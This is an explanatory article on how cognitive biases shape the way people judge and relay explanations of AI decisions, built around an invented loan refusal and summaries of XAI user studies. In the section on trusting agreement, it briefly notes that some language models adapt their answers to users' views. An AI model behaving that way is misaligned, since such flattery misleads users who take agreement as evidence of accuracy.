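# How cognitive biases and preferences shape the way explanations of AI decisions are received and passed on

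## What an AI explanation is and how it reaches other people

An AI explanation is an account given to a person of why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals and employers need such accounts because a model that scores a loan application, flags a scan or ranks a candidate usually returns only a number or a label, without reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that supplies the reasons, and much of its work has gone into techniques for extracting them from models. People judge an explanation partly on grounds that have little to do with its accuracy, such as whether it fits what they already believed or who vouches for it, and they may do so again when they repeat it to someone else.

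This repetition matters because the person affected by an AI decision often never sees the system. A bank customer, for example, hears about the decision from a member of staff. The staff member is an intermediary, someone who receives an AI decision or explanation and passes it on. The customer is a third party, someone who is given an explanation of the AI's decision but doesn't use the AI directly. Managers, auditors and regulators can also be third parties.

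### One rejected loan, explained three ways

In an invented example, a woman applies to her bank for a loan of £10,000. A model estimates a 14% probability that she will default, and the bank turns down anyone above 10%. An explanation tool lists her short job tenure (seven months) and high card balances as the two main factors. A loan officer who did not build the model and cannot see inside it has to explain the decision to her.

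The tool's list is the top of a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Suppose the average applicant has a 5% chance of default. The attribution divides the gap between that average and her 14% among the inputs: job tenure adds 6 percentage points, card balances add 3, loan size adds 1, and income subtracts 1. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, produce weights of this general sort for any predictive model, which is a large part of their appeal.

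Assume for simplicity that the contributions on her list add up. If she acts on the second-biggest reason and pays her cards down to a typical level, her estimate falls by 3 points to 11%, and the bank turns her down again. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that an input can carry a large weight and still not affect the decision. Weights explain the model's prediction, but the customer wants to know about the decision, which also depends on the bank's cutoff. She also can't tell from the weights whether she must change one thing or both, or whether changing both would be enough.

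A counterfactual explanation answers that more directly, because it states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out the standard form: the model returned this score because the variables had these values, and with those other values, all else constant, it would have returned a different score. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For the loan, one counterfactual is a typical job tenure of, say, three years, which brings the estimate down to 8%. This is accurate but of little use to her this year. Another is to bring the card balances down to a typical level and ask for only £6,000. If the smaller loan takes off 2 points, the estimate falls to 9%. Lower balances alone would give 11% and the smaller loan alone 12%, neither of which is enough, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues would call the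 pair irreducible.

Both counterfactuals are correct, but each would have her do something different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that a single counterfactual may depend on something the person cannot change, and recommends offering several. The advice also assumes that the model will be the same when the applicant comes back, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. A bank that retrains its model in spring may refuse a customer who did exactly what it told her to do in winter.

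An explanation can also be a written rationale, such as "We could not approve the loan because your short employment history and existing card debt suggest that repayments would be hard to sustain." This is easier to read than a list of weights, but it adds a claim about how hard the applicant would find the repayments, which was not in the tool's output. The model had learned that people with figures like hers default more often, and the rationale presents that group pattern as an account of her own situation.

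### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two, and the loan example shows the risk. Suppose the model relied on the applicant's postcode, but the tool, which works by approximation, named job tenure because people in that postcode often change jobs. The officer finds "short job tenure" sensible and passes it on, unintentionally giving the applicant a false reason. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If submitting the form at a certain hour had counted against her, most people would take a faithful explanation for a software fault.

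The officer cannot catch this by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not have needed the explanation, so human ratings measure only plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would appear only with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

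Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, for example by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. These tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, and want them to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. That seems the right standard for a bank, which needs to know whether its tool is faithful enough for applications like this one.

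Plausibility is much easier to achieve. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martens and colleagues in which general users compared raw explanations with stories that a language model had written around them. The users found the story more convincing than the raw feature attribution in 93% of cases, and more convincing than the raw counterfactual in 90%.

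### Accepting an explanation and relying on it well

Suppose the officer can overrule the model. If she reads the explanation, nods and lets the refusal stand, she has accepted it, but that doesn't mean she should have. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat this as necessary for a person to complement the system.

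*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how far acceptance and appropriate reliance can diverge. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of all decisions in each of the four possible cases, first for participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict, then for those who also saw a written explanation of it.

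| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate: 50.8% → 53.9% | Under-reliance: 24.2% → 21.1% |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: 14.1% → 15.0% | Appropriate: 10.9% → 10.0% |

Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 63.9% with explanations because people followed the AI somewhat more often, and it was right three times out of four. A participant who had agreed with the AI every time, without reading a word, would have scored 75%. Across all versions of the task, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

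Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had found a similar pattern and read it more hopefully. Their 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the AI's verdict, then could change their minds. Recording the initial answer makes two finer measures possible:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
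- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply deferring more, since that would have significantly reduced self-reliance. They may be right, but failing to detect a drop in an experiment of this size is weak evidence that there was none. Mishra and colleagues interpret both sets of results as showing that people follow the AI more without getting better at spotting its errors. Trust ratings in the hotel study barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although behaviour had changed.

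Automation bias, or following a machine's output without enough checking, contributes to over-reliance, while under-reliance comes partly from algorithm aversion, which is declining to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance against correct answers. It lists feature-based and example-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but finds that cognitive forcing, or designs that push people to think before they accept the advice, did help.

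Unlike the officer, the applicant cannot overrule the refusal. She can only accept or dispute it, and a plausible rationale presumably makes her less likely to dispute it, whether or not the refusal was sound.

### From the model to the applicant

An explanation goes through several steps before it reaches her, and each step can remove or add something. The model produces 14%, which the bank's rule turns into a refusal because it is above the 10% cut-off. The feature attribution doesn't include that cut-off, so the explanation omits it from the outset. The tool then scores all the model's inputs, perhaps thirty, and displays two. Somebody at the bank or its software supplier has also chosen to show the database column for months with the current employer as "short job tenure", and "short" is already a judgement.

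The officer then explains the decision to the applicant, and might mention only her job because card debt is awkward to raise, soften "short job tenure" to "your employment situation", or leave out that a model was involved. Intermediaries vary in what they do, and in some countries the law sets a minimum for what the applicant must be told. That evening the applicant tells her husband that the bank only lends to people with steady jobs. The bank has no such policy, and her short job tenure accounted for six percentage points in an estimate.

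The people along this path need different things. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by knowledge and purpose. Bankers and doctors know their field well but the technology poorly, and want help with a decision. Customers and patients know little about either, and want to understand or contest what happened to them. Auditors know both moderately well and want to check for fairness and compliance. The paper recommends counterfactuals for all of these groups, and methods such as SHAP and LIME mainly for developers and auditors. These recommendations come from a design proposal, not a user study, but if they are right, the bank in the example has given its loan officer an explanation better suited to the people who built the model.

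### Heuristics, biases and how people explain

Most people don't work through an explanation line by line. Instead, they use heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easier cue. For example, a person may judge whether a reason sounds like one a bank would have, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. When a shortcut systematically leads people away from a stated standard of good reasoning, the result is a cognitive bias. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, contrasts the careful reading that developers assume with the quick, low-effort reading that people mostly do, and warns that readers can overestimate how much they have understood.

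People use shortcuts when they give explanations as well as when they receive them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. The applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "when you approved my colleague" or "when you approved me last year", and the same attribution could answer one of these questions well and the other badly.

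Explanations are also selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event, and explainers pick one or two causes out of very many, influenced by cognitive biases. Explanations are social too, because explainers adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes. The listener cares about a subset of the causes, and the explainer, in Miller's phrase, selects "a subset of this subset". Miller adds that citing probabilities persuades people less than citing causes, which would explain a preference for "repayments would be hard to sustain" over "people like you default more often".

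On this view, the loan officer who mentions only the job is explaining the way people ordinarily do. Most of Miller's material, though, concerns people explaining everyday events and one another's behaviour. Miller extends it to AI with de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the same sort of explanation from them as they do from people.

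For work on AI explanations themselves, the broadest map is a systematic review by Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*. They started from 285 papers, kept 37, and found four ways in which biases and explanation systems affect each other:

1. Biases affect how designers build explanation methods. People expect an explanation to be an exchange, for instance, which favours interactive tools.
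2. Biases distort the user studies that evaluate these methods, as when participants' preferences or background knowledge colour their verdicts.
3. Some explanations reduce a bias, such as excessive optimism about an algorithm before using it.
4. Other explanations make a bias worse, as when people skip the demanding work of analysing an explanation and over-rely on it.

The examples come from Brand's (2023) summary of the review. Brand counts 53 separate biases in the review and notes that Bertrand and colleagues often prefer the term "explanatory heuristics", because many of these tendencies are how people normally explain things and need not lead to error. The review centres on a person deciding with an AI's help, so it covers the loan officer better than it covers the applicant.

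Three kinds of research provide evidence about these tendencies. The most direct evidence comes from studies of AI explanations, such as the used-car experiment, in which researchers vary the explanation and record what people do. Studies of AI advice or adoption are less direct because they show whether people follow a recommendation or adopt a system, and someone can follow an algorithm without believing its reasons or even seeing any. General psychology, including most of what Miller reviews, applies to AI explanations only by analogy, even when its findings are solid.

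Even the most direct grade of evidence is limited by who took part and what they had to do. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan-approval experiment, participants rated their familiarity with loan applications at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. A loan officer would score higher and might behave differently. The participants who judged used cars and hotel reviews also decided only for themselves and didn't have to explain the answer to a customer.

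## Explanations that fit what people already believe

Suppose the loan officer has long believed that people who often change jobs are bad at repaying loans, and the tool lists short job tenure as the main reason for a refusal. She might like the explanation because it is familiar. She might trust the system more because its reason matches something she had noticed herself. Or she might become more certain of her belief about job-changers, even though an explanation that contradicted it last week did not change her mind.

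Researchers use the term confirmation bias for several reactions to explanations that fit what people already believe. It means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of those beliefs. But a person can like an explanation without trusting the system behind it, or follow the AI's advice without changing their mind. Researchers measure liking by asking which explanations people prefer, and trust by asking for ratings or counting how often people follow the AI. They can detect a change of belief only if they also recorded what people thought beforehand.

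*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias, drawn from Nickerson's review of the general psychology: a firm commitment to the belief, evidence ambiguous enough to seem supportive, a credible source, and a personal motive for reaching a particular conclusion. At least three of these probably hold when an experienced loan officer reads a two-item list of reasons from the bank's official tool.

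### When agreement is a good reason for trust

People often can't check an AI directly, so they compare its answers with their own. This can be rational. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that an applicant is creditworthy. She knows only that the bank's new AI is either right 90% of the time or guessing, and so right 50% of the time. She thinks the two are equally likely.

An accurate AI would agree with her if the applicant is creditworthy and the AI gets it right (0.9 × 0.9), or if the applicant is not creditworthy and the AI gets it wrong (0.1 × 0.1). That adds up to 82%. A guessing AI would agree 50% of the time. So if the AI agrees, the probability that it is accurate is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50), or about 62%. If it disagrees, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%.

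Her opinion of the applicant should change too. Before hearing the verdict, she expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. The same kind of calculation then gives the last column of the table.

| | How often she should expect this | AI is the accurate kind | Applicant is creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | – | 50% | 90% |
| AI agrees | 66% | 62% | 95% |
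| AI disagrees | 34% | 26% | 79% |

An officer who trusts the AI more when it agrees with her is therefore doing nothing wrong. But disagreement should still move her opinion of the applicant by 11 points, compared with 5 for agreement, because she expected the AI to agree.

All of this depends on how sure she was to begin with. If she had been only 50% sure about the applicant, an accurate AI would have agreed with her half the time, just as often as one that guessed at random, so she would have learned nothing about the AI from its agreement. The same reasoning applies to explanations. If she has good grounds for thinking that job tenure matters, a model that ignores it is more likely to be bad. But agreement is not evidence of quality if the system adapts its answers to the user's views, as some language models do.

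### What would count as bias

One mistake would be to count the same disagreement twice. When the AI disagrees with her, the officer lowers her estimate of the chance that it is accurate to 26%, then weighs its verdict as if she had held that estimate all along. She ends up 85% sure of the applicant when she should be 79% sure. If she does the same with agreement, she ends up 96% sure instead of 95%. She expects the AI to agree 66% of the time, so she can expect to end up about 93% sure on average, although correct updating would keep that average at 90%. Someone who can predict, before seeing the evidence, that it will make her surer on average is weighing it wrongly.

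Her 90% might also be wrong. Suppose only 60% of the applicants she feels this sure about are creditworthy. An AI that is right 90% of the time will then disagree with her in 42% of these cases. She expected 18% disagreement from an accurate AI and 50% from a guessing one, so after enough cases she will reason correctly, from a 90% she never questioned, to the false conclusion that the AI is guessing.

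Checking an AI's recommendation less carefully because it matches one's own view would also be a bias. Health Education England's guidance on clinicians' use of AI describes confirmation bias as uncritically accepting AI-derived information that fits the clinician's intuition, potentially ignoring evidence that they should rely on it little in that case. It describes rejection bias as dismissing a recommendation without due consideration because it contradicts that intuition. By these definitions, a clinician can trust an AI more when it agrees with her without being biased, provided she would still notice that the scan came from a type of patient the system handles badly.

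### Beliefs that move only one way

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on changes of belief, from an earlier pair of experiments with feature attributions. In one, 153 people from the German property industry estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They used sliders to state how many euros they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or took off the price. They then priced eight more flats. Some had no help, some saw an AI's predicted price, and some saw the predicted price with SHAP values for the three attributes. Afterwards everyone set the sliders again.

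The experts learned from the AI only when they could see its explanations. They moved their sliders by an average of €166 without help, €165 when they saw the AI's prices, and €299 when they saw explanations.

The experts learned unevenly, however. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it matched the expert's belief about the direction of an effect, such as whether a balcony raises or lowers the price. For every extra €100 in the explanation, the expert's later belief was about €47 higher if the explanation was confirming and €30 higher if it was conflicting. The gap was wider for beliefs that experts held confidently, at €45 and €15. For less confident beliefs, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

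Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because someone who updated beliefs rationally would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. That holds if the expert already knows how good the AI is. If she doesn't, disagreement lowers her opinion of the AI, mainly where she is confident, as in the loan example. This would produce the pattern they found. Their measure of agreement is also coarse, since it would count an expert as confirmed if she thought a balcony added €2,000 and the explanation said €100. The property experiment shows that beliefs changed unevenly, but that could have been reasonable.

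Their experiment with 607 lay participants is better evidence of a mistake. Each participant repeatedly decided whether to lend 10 units of play money, convertible into real pay, to a borrower who might return 20 or nothing. They saw ten facts about each borrower, mostly personality traits such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and twenty with an AI's prediction, then decided again about the first ten borrowers without it. Half the participants also saw LIME explanations of the predictions.

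At the start, participants gave most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They cut its weight by 45% while they could see the explanations but returned to their old habit afterwards, so people can evidently follow an explanation while it is on the screen without believing it. In contrast, the explanations matched participants' existing leaning against competitive borrowers and towards patient ones. After the explanations were gone, they still gave competitiveness about 149% more weight than at the start and patience 59% more, compared with participants who had seen only predictions.

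The stronger belief about competitive borrowers cost participants money. Among those who saw explanations, the share making the better-paying choice fell from 60.7% in the first decisions to 56.5% in the last, while among those who saw only predictions it rose from 60.3% to 62.7%. The harm was greatest when the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay. Participants with explanations overruled that prediction 46.5% of the time and chose correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% and 78.9% for those without explanations. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so anyone who overruled it for that reason was counting the trait twice. Staff who think they understand a model may overrule it in the same way.

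The participants never found out who had repaid, which helped the error last. A loan officer eventually sees defaults, but only among the applicants her bank accepted. If she wrongly turns down job-changers, she won't find out that they would have repaid.

Participants' trust in the AI also affected whether they learned from it. In *Expl(AI)ned*, a working-paper version of the lending experiment, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) split participants by how accurate they thought the AI was. Those who guessed 75% or more changed the weight they gave to borrowers' traits, though they kept relying on agreeableness. The rest mostly did not change their weights. The AI was right about 70% of the time on these borrowers, so many of the people who learned from it had probably overrated it.

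People can also apply what they learn from explanations where it doesn't hold. After the pricing task, the property experts valued a flat in Chemnitz without any help. Chemnitz is an eastern German city with a very different housing market, which the model did not cover. The earlier explanations had linked a high share of Green voters to prices about €650 per square metre higher in Frankfurt and Cologne. For a Chemnitz flat in a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen those explanations gave an average of €3,140, against €4,752 from experts who had done the pricing task without help. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €5,231. The estimates from experts who had seen the explanations were no less accurate overall.

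### Job counsellors and familiar causes

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field study of this question. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres in a European country used an AI that rated newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to each rating. Counsellors at all six centres then kept or changed the rating and scored their confidence in the final version from 1 to 5.

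The researchers used the counsellors' past ratings to identify the seven features that mattered most to them, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They then compared cases in which the AI's top six features included at least four of these with cases in which they included none. The average confidence ratings below are derived from their regression. For the centres without explanations, the columns refer to the features the tool would have listed.

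| | No familiar causes in the AI's top six | Four or more familiar causes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations not shown | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Explanations shown | 3.63 | 3.77 |

When explanations were shown, confidence was 0.14 points higher for familiar causes than for unfamiliar ones, and when they weren't, it was 0.14 points lower. This 0.28-point gap is the study's main result, and Wan and colleagues interpret it as confirmation bias. But most of it came from unfamiliar causes, for which confidence was lower at centres with explanations than at those without (3.63 against 3.88). For familiar causes, confidence was only slightly higher with explanations (3.77 against 3.73). The gap fell to 0.08 points when the low-overlap group included cases with one familiar cause, and to 0.03 when it included cases with two.

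Wan and colleagues argue that such differences in confidence are unwarranted and could lead to unfair decisions. In their example, two job candidates have the same predicted performance, one because of a PhD and the other because of an online course certificate. A manager who believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and hire that person. Their argument is plausible, but the study did not compare the accuracy of the counsellors' confident and hesitant ratings. A counsellor may be right to doubt a rating when the reasons for it look odd.

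The researchers assigned explanations by job centre, with three centres in each group, but treated each rating as a separate observation in their significance tests, so the result is less certain than it looks. They argue that ordinary differences between centres would be unlikely to produce an effect that grows with the amount of overlap. The counsellors had also seen the AI's rating before giving their own, so some of the causes counted as theirs may have come from the AI.

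Wan and colleagues identify a risk of misreading that applies to any feature attribution. When an explanation lists "over 56", it means that age raised the model's estimate. Counsellors can easily take it to mean that age causes long-term unemployment, particularly if they already thought so.

### Clinicians and patients who decide first

In health care, people often form a diagnosis before they consult an AI. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave written cases to mental-health professionals and psychology students, who made a diagnosis and then saw triage advice from a mock AI. Participants trusted the advice more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who reported greater expertise were more sceptical of advice that didn't match.

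The acceptance result is close to inevitable, since accepting advice you already agree with doesn't require changing your mind. The trust result is more informative, but rational updating would produce it too, and a real expert should be harder to persuade than a novice. The experiment also concerns advice, so it is only indirect evidence of how clinicians judge reasons.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues followed this with an experiment on self-diagnosis. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, supposedly an AI, then recommended a diagnosis and explained in two or three sentences how it related to the symptoms. It agreed with the participant in half the cases. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

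| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before and after | 4.46 → 5.42 | 4.42 → 4.34 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

A warm, human-sounding voice and a flat, mechanical one had the same effect, although participants rated them very differently.

When the AI contradicted people's diagnosis, they gave it up nearly half the time, which looks more like deference than stubbornness. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias could explain the switching. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, which rose by almost a point after the AI agreed and barely fell after it disagreed. They argue that people equally sensitive to both would have lost about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement.

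That isn't quite right when people can change their diagnosis. Suppose someone gives one diagnosis a 50% chance and two others 25% each, and knows that the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly. If the AI agrees with her, she should be 82% sure. If it recommends one of the others, she should switch to it and be 61% sure. Without any bias, her confidence in her chosen answer rises by 32 percentage points after agreement and 11 after disagreement. In the experiment, participants who switched became slightly more confident (+0.24), and those who kept their diagnosis became less so (−0.36). That drop is still much smaller than the gain after agreement, which may be a sign of bias. But the people who kept their diagnosis probably thought least of the AI to begin with, which could also explain why their confidence fell so little.

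The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether anyone ended up worse off. A study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, described by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, comes closer to showing harm. When an AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, the pathologist became more attached to that estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. It is probably the most worrying case in practice, because nobody has a reason to check the estimate again.

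### An experiment that found little effect

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that people defer more to an AI that has often agreed with them. Such deference would be expected if agreement builds trust. In the study, 493 American crowd workers predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years of release. For each defendant, they made a prediction, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their answer.

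The first 15 cases included ten hard ones. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the AI agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of these. Some participants also learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested. In the next 15 cases, past agreement had almost no effect on how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Among participants who got no feedback on outcomes, those whose AI had agreed with them on five hard cases switched to its answer somewhat more often than those whose AI had agreed on one. The evidence for this difference was weak, and the group with the most agreement showed no clear further increase.

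Agreement made people more confident in their own ability, but only when they received no feedback. In that case, those in the middle group rated their ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose AI had almost always disagreed.

People often take another person's similarity to themselves as a sign of reliability, but Fogliato and colleagues suggest that they may not treat algorithms the same way. The loan example offers a simpler explanation. The researchers varied agreement only on hard cases, where participants were right 45% of the time and less certain of their answers, and they had told everyone that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. Someone who is unsure of her own answer and already knows something about the AI's quality learns little from whether it agrees with her. Fogliato and colleagues contrast their study with that of Lu and Yin (2021), who found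 that people did use agreement to judge reliability in cases where they were confident.

None of these participants saw explanations, and 369 others had failed the attention checks. The result still makes it hard to claim that people simply defer to an AI that has agreed with them before. Feedback on outcomes also made people rely less on the AI, so an officer who regularly learns how her past cases turned out may depend less on agreement as a guide.

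### Expected and surprising outputs

Beliefs also affect whether people want an explanation. *The Challenges of Providing Explanations of AI Systems When They Do Not Behave like Users Expect* (Riveiro and Thill, 2022) showed people the outputs of a text classifier and asked what sort of explanation they would prefer. When the output was what they expected, most wanted no explanation, and those who wanted one preferred to hear which features of the text had led to the output. When the output surprised them, they agreed much less about what they wanted, and those who answered in their own words leaned slightly towards an account of how the system worked internally.

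An earlier experiment by Riveiro and Thill (2021), with 181 participants, compared explanations of why the system chose a category with explanations of why it chose that category instead of another. The first type worked well when the output was expected, but neither type worked well when it was surprising.

People who reject an explanation that contradicts their expectations may do so because it doesn't answer their question. An officer who expected an approval and sees a refusal explained by "short job tenure" still doesn't know why tenure outweighed the applicant's good salary, or whether the system misread the form, so it is reasonable for her to ask for more. The problem is that she asks no questions when she expected the refusal, even if the model reached it for a bad reason.

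### Culture and ways of thinking

People also bring broader views to an explanation, including views about what counts as a cause. In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) compared how English-language and Chinese-language newspapers in America reported the same murders. The English-language reports put more weight on the killer's character, and the Chinese-language reports more on the circumstances. Other psychologists have found similar differences between many Western and non-Western groups. By analogy, one loan applicant might hear "short job tenure" as a judgement on her reliability, while another might want to know whether the bank had considered that the local factory closed.

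Hardly anyone has tested whether such differences carry over to AI explanations. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations and ignored relevant cultural differences, yet drew conclusions about people in general. Most of the 30 or so literature reviews they examined did not mention the problem. The experiments on agreement have a similar limitation. Fogliato and colleagues recruited in the United States, Wan and colleagues worked in a European country, and the property experts and self-diagnosis participants did their tasks in Germany or in German.

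Differences in thinking style within a culture have had less effect than one might expect. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, the 2025 loan-approval experiment, compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who avoid it. Both groups ranked explanations below the applicant's details in importance but above the AI's prediction and its stated confidence. They did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their decisions or in how mentally demanding they found the task.

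## Simple explanations and statements that merely sound like reasons

An explanation can also persuade people who had no prior opinion about its content, because it names a single, tidy cause or is simply worded like a reason. Either can satisfy the loan officer before she asks whether the explanation is right.

### The pull of a single cause

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) measured how much probability people will give up for a simpler explanation, defined as one with fewer causes. Students imagined being doctors treating an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. Without further information, 96% of the students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

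Choosing the single disease is sensible if the three diseases are about equally common, because few patients will have two uncommon diseases at once. Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, 268 had the second disease and 280 had the third. The probability of having the single disease is 50/750, or 6.7%. If the other two occur independently, the probability of having both is 268/750 × 280/750, or 13.3%. The pair is twice as likely, but two-thirds of the students who saw these figures still chose the single disease.

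Another 108 students got no totals and had to learn the frequencies by watching test results for individual aliens on a screen. The table compares the two groups.

| Probability of the single disease | Probability of the pair | Chose the single disease (totals on paper) | Chose the single disease (results on screen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.4% | 94% | 96% |
| 6.7% | 7.4% | 89% | 59% |
| 6.7% | 13.3% | 67% | 56% |
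| 6.7% | 67.2% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo calculates that the students who were given totals behaved as if they had started out believing the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair, and had then weighed the figures correctly. The pair therefore had to be about four times as likely before half of them would choose it. For the students who watched the test results, the factor was about two. Both estimates assume that an unbiased group would divide in proportion to the probabilities, so that a third would choose the single disease when the pair was twice as likely. People who always picked the likelier explanation would never choose the single disease in that case, so by that standard the students' preference for simplicity was even stronger.

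The most satisfying explanation need not be the most likely one, so these choices were not necessarily mistakes, but asking which explanation was most likely made little difference. When the pair was one and a half times as likely, 61% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation and 46% chose it as the most likely, a gap that could be due to chance. Answers changed much more when Lombrozo added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, with only 17% then choosing the single disease. Most students could multiply probabilities when a separate question required it, so many of them evidently didn't think to do so when choosing an explanation.

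The choice of explanation may also have affected what students remembered. In the on-screen version, about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 29% on average, compared with 10% among the others. When the pair was twice as likely, the averages were 19% and 8%. Lombrozo argues that commitment to the explanation inflated the estimates, because students estimated accurately when the single disease was a likely answer. The high estimates may also have led to the choice, since students who thought the single disease was common had a good reason to choose it.

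The preference for simple explanations is probably weaker for loan refusals than for the alien diseases in Lombrozo's task. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, an experiment with 544 adults, found the preference strongest when the explanations had to cover two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's task. The preference was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. A loan refusal is a single effect that several inputs usually produce jointly.

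Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people use two opposing shortcuts. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely in general, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts of the case. A list of eight factors could therefore impress an applicant more than a single factor.

Another difference is that an officer who mentions only job tenure is shortening a single explanation, while Lombrozo's students chose between rival ones.

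### Explaining a claim makes it seem more likely

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that people who set out to explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. While they do this, they see the problem in terms of that claim, interpret the evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. They can therefore become more confident without learning anything new.

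This could easily happen to staff who pass on AI decisions. Suppose the loan officer has to tell the applicant why the bank refused her. The officer starts from the refusal and looks through the file for facts that explain it. She finds the seven months in the job and the card balances, but has no reason to look for the savings account that counts in the applicant's favor. By the end, she may be more convinced that the refusal was right. Koehler's evidence comes from general psychology, so applying it here is an analogy, but the officer's task closely resembles the participants'.

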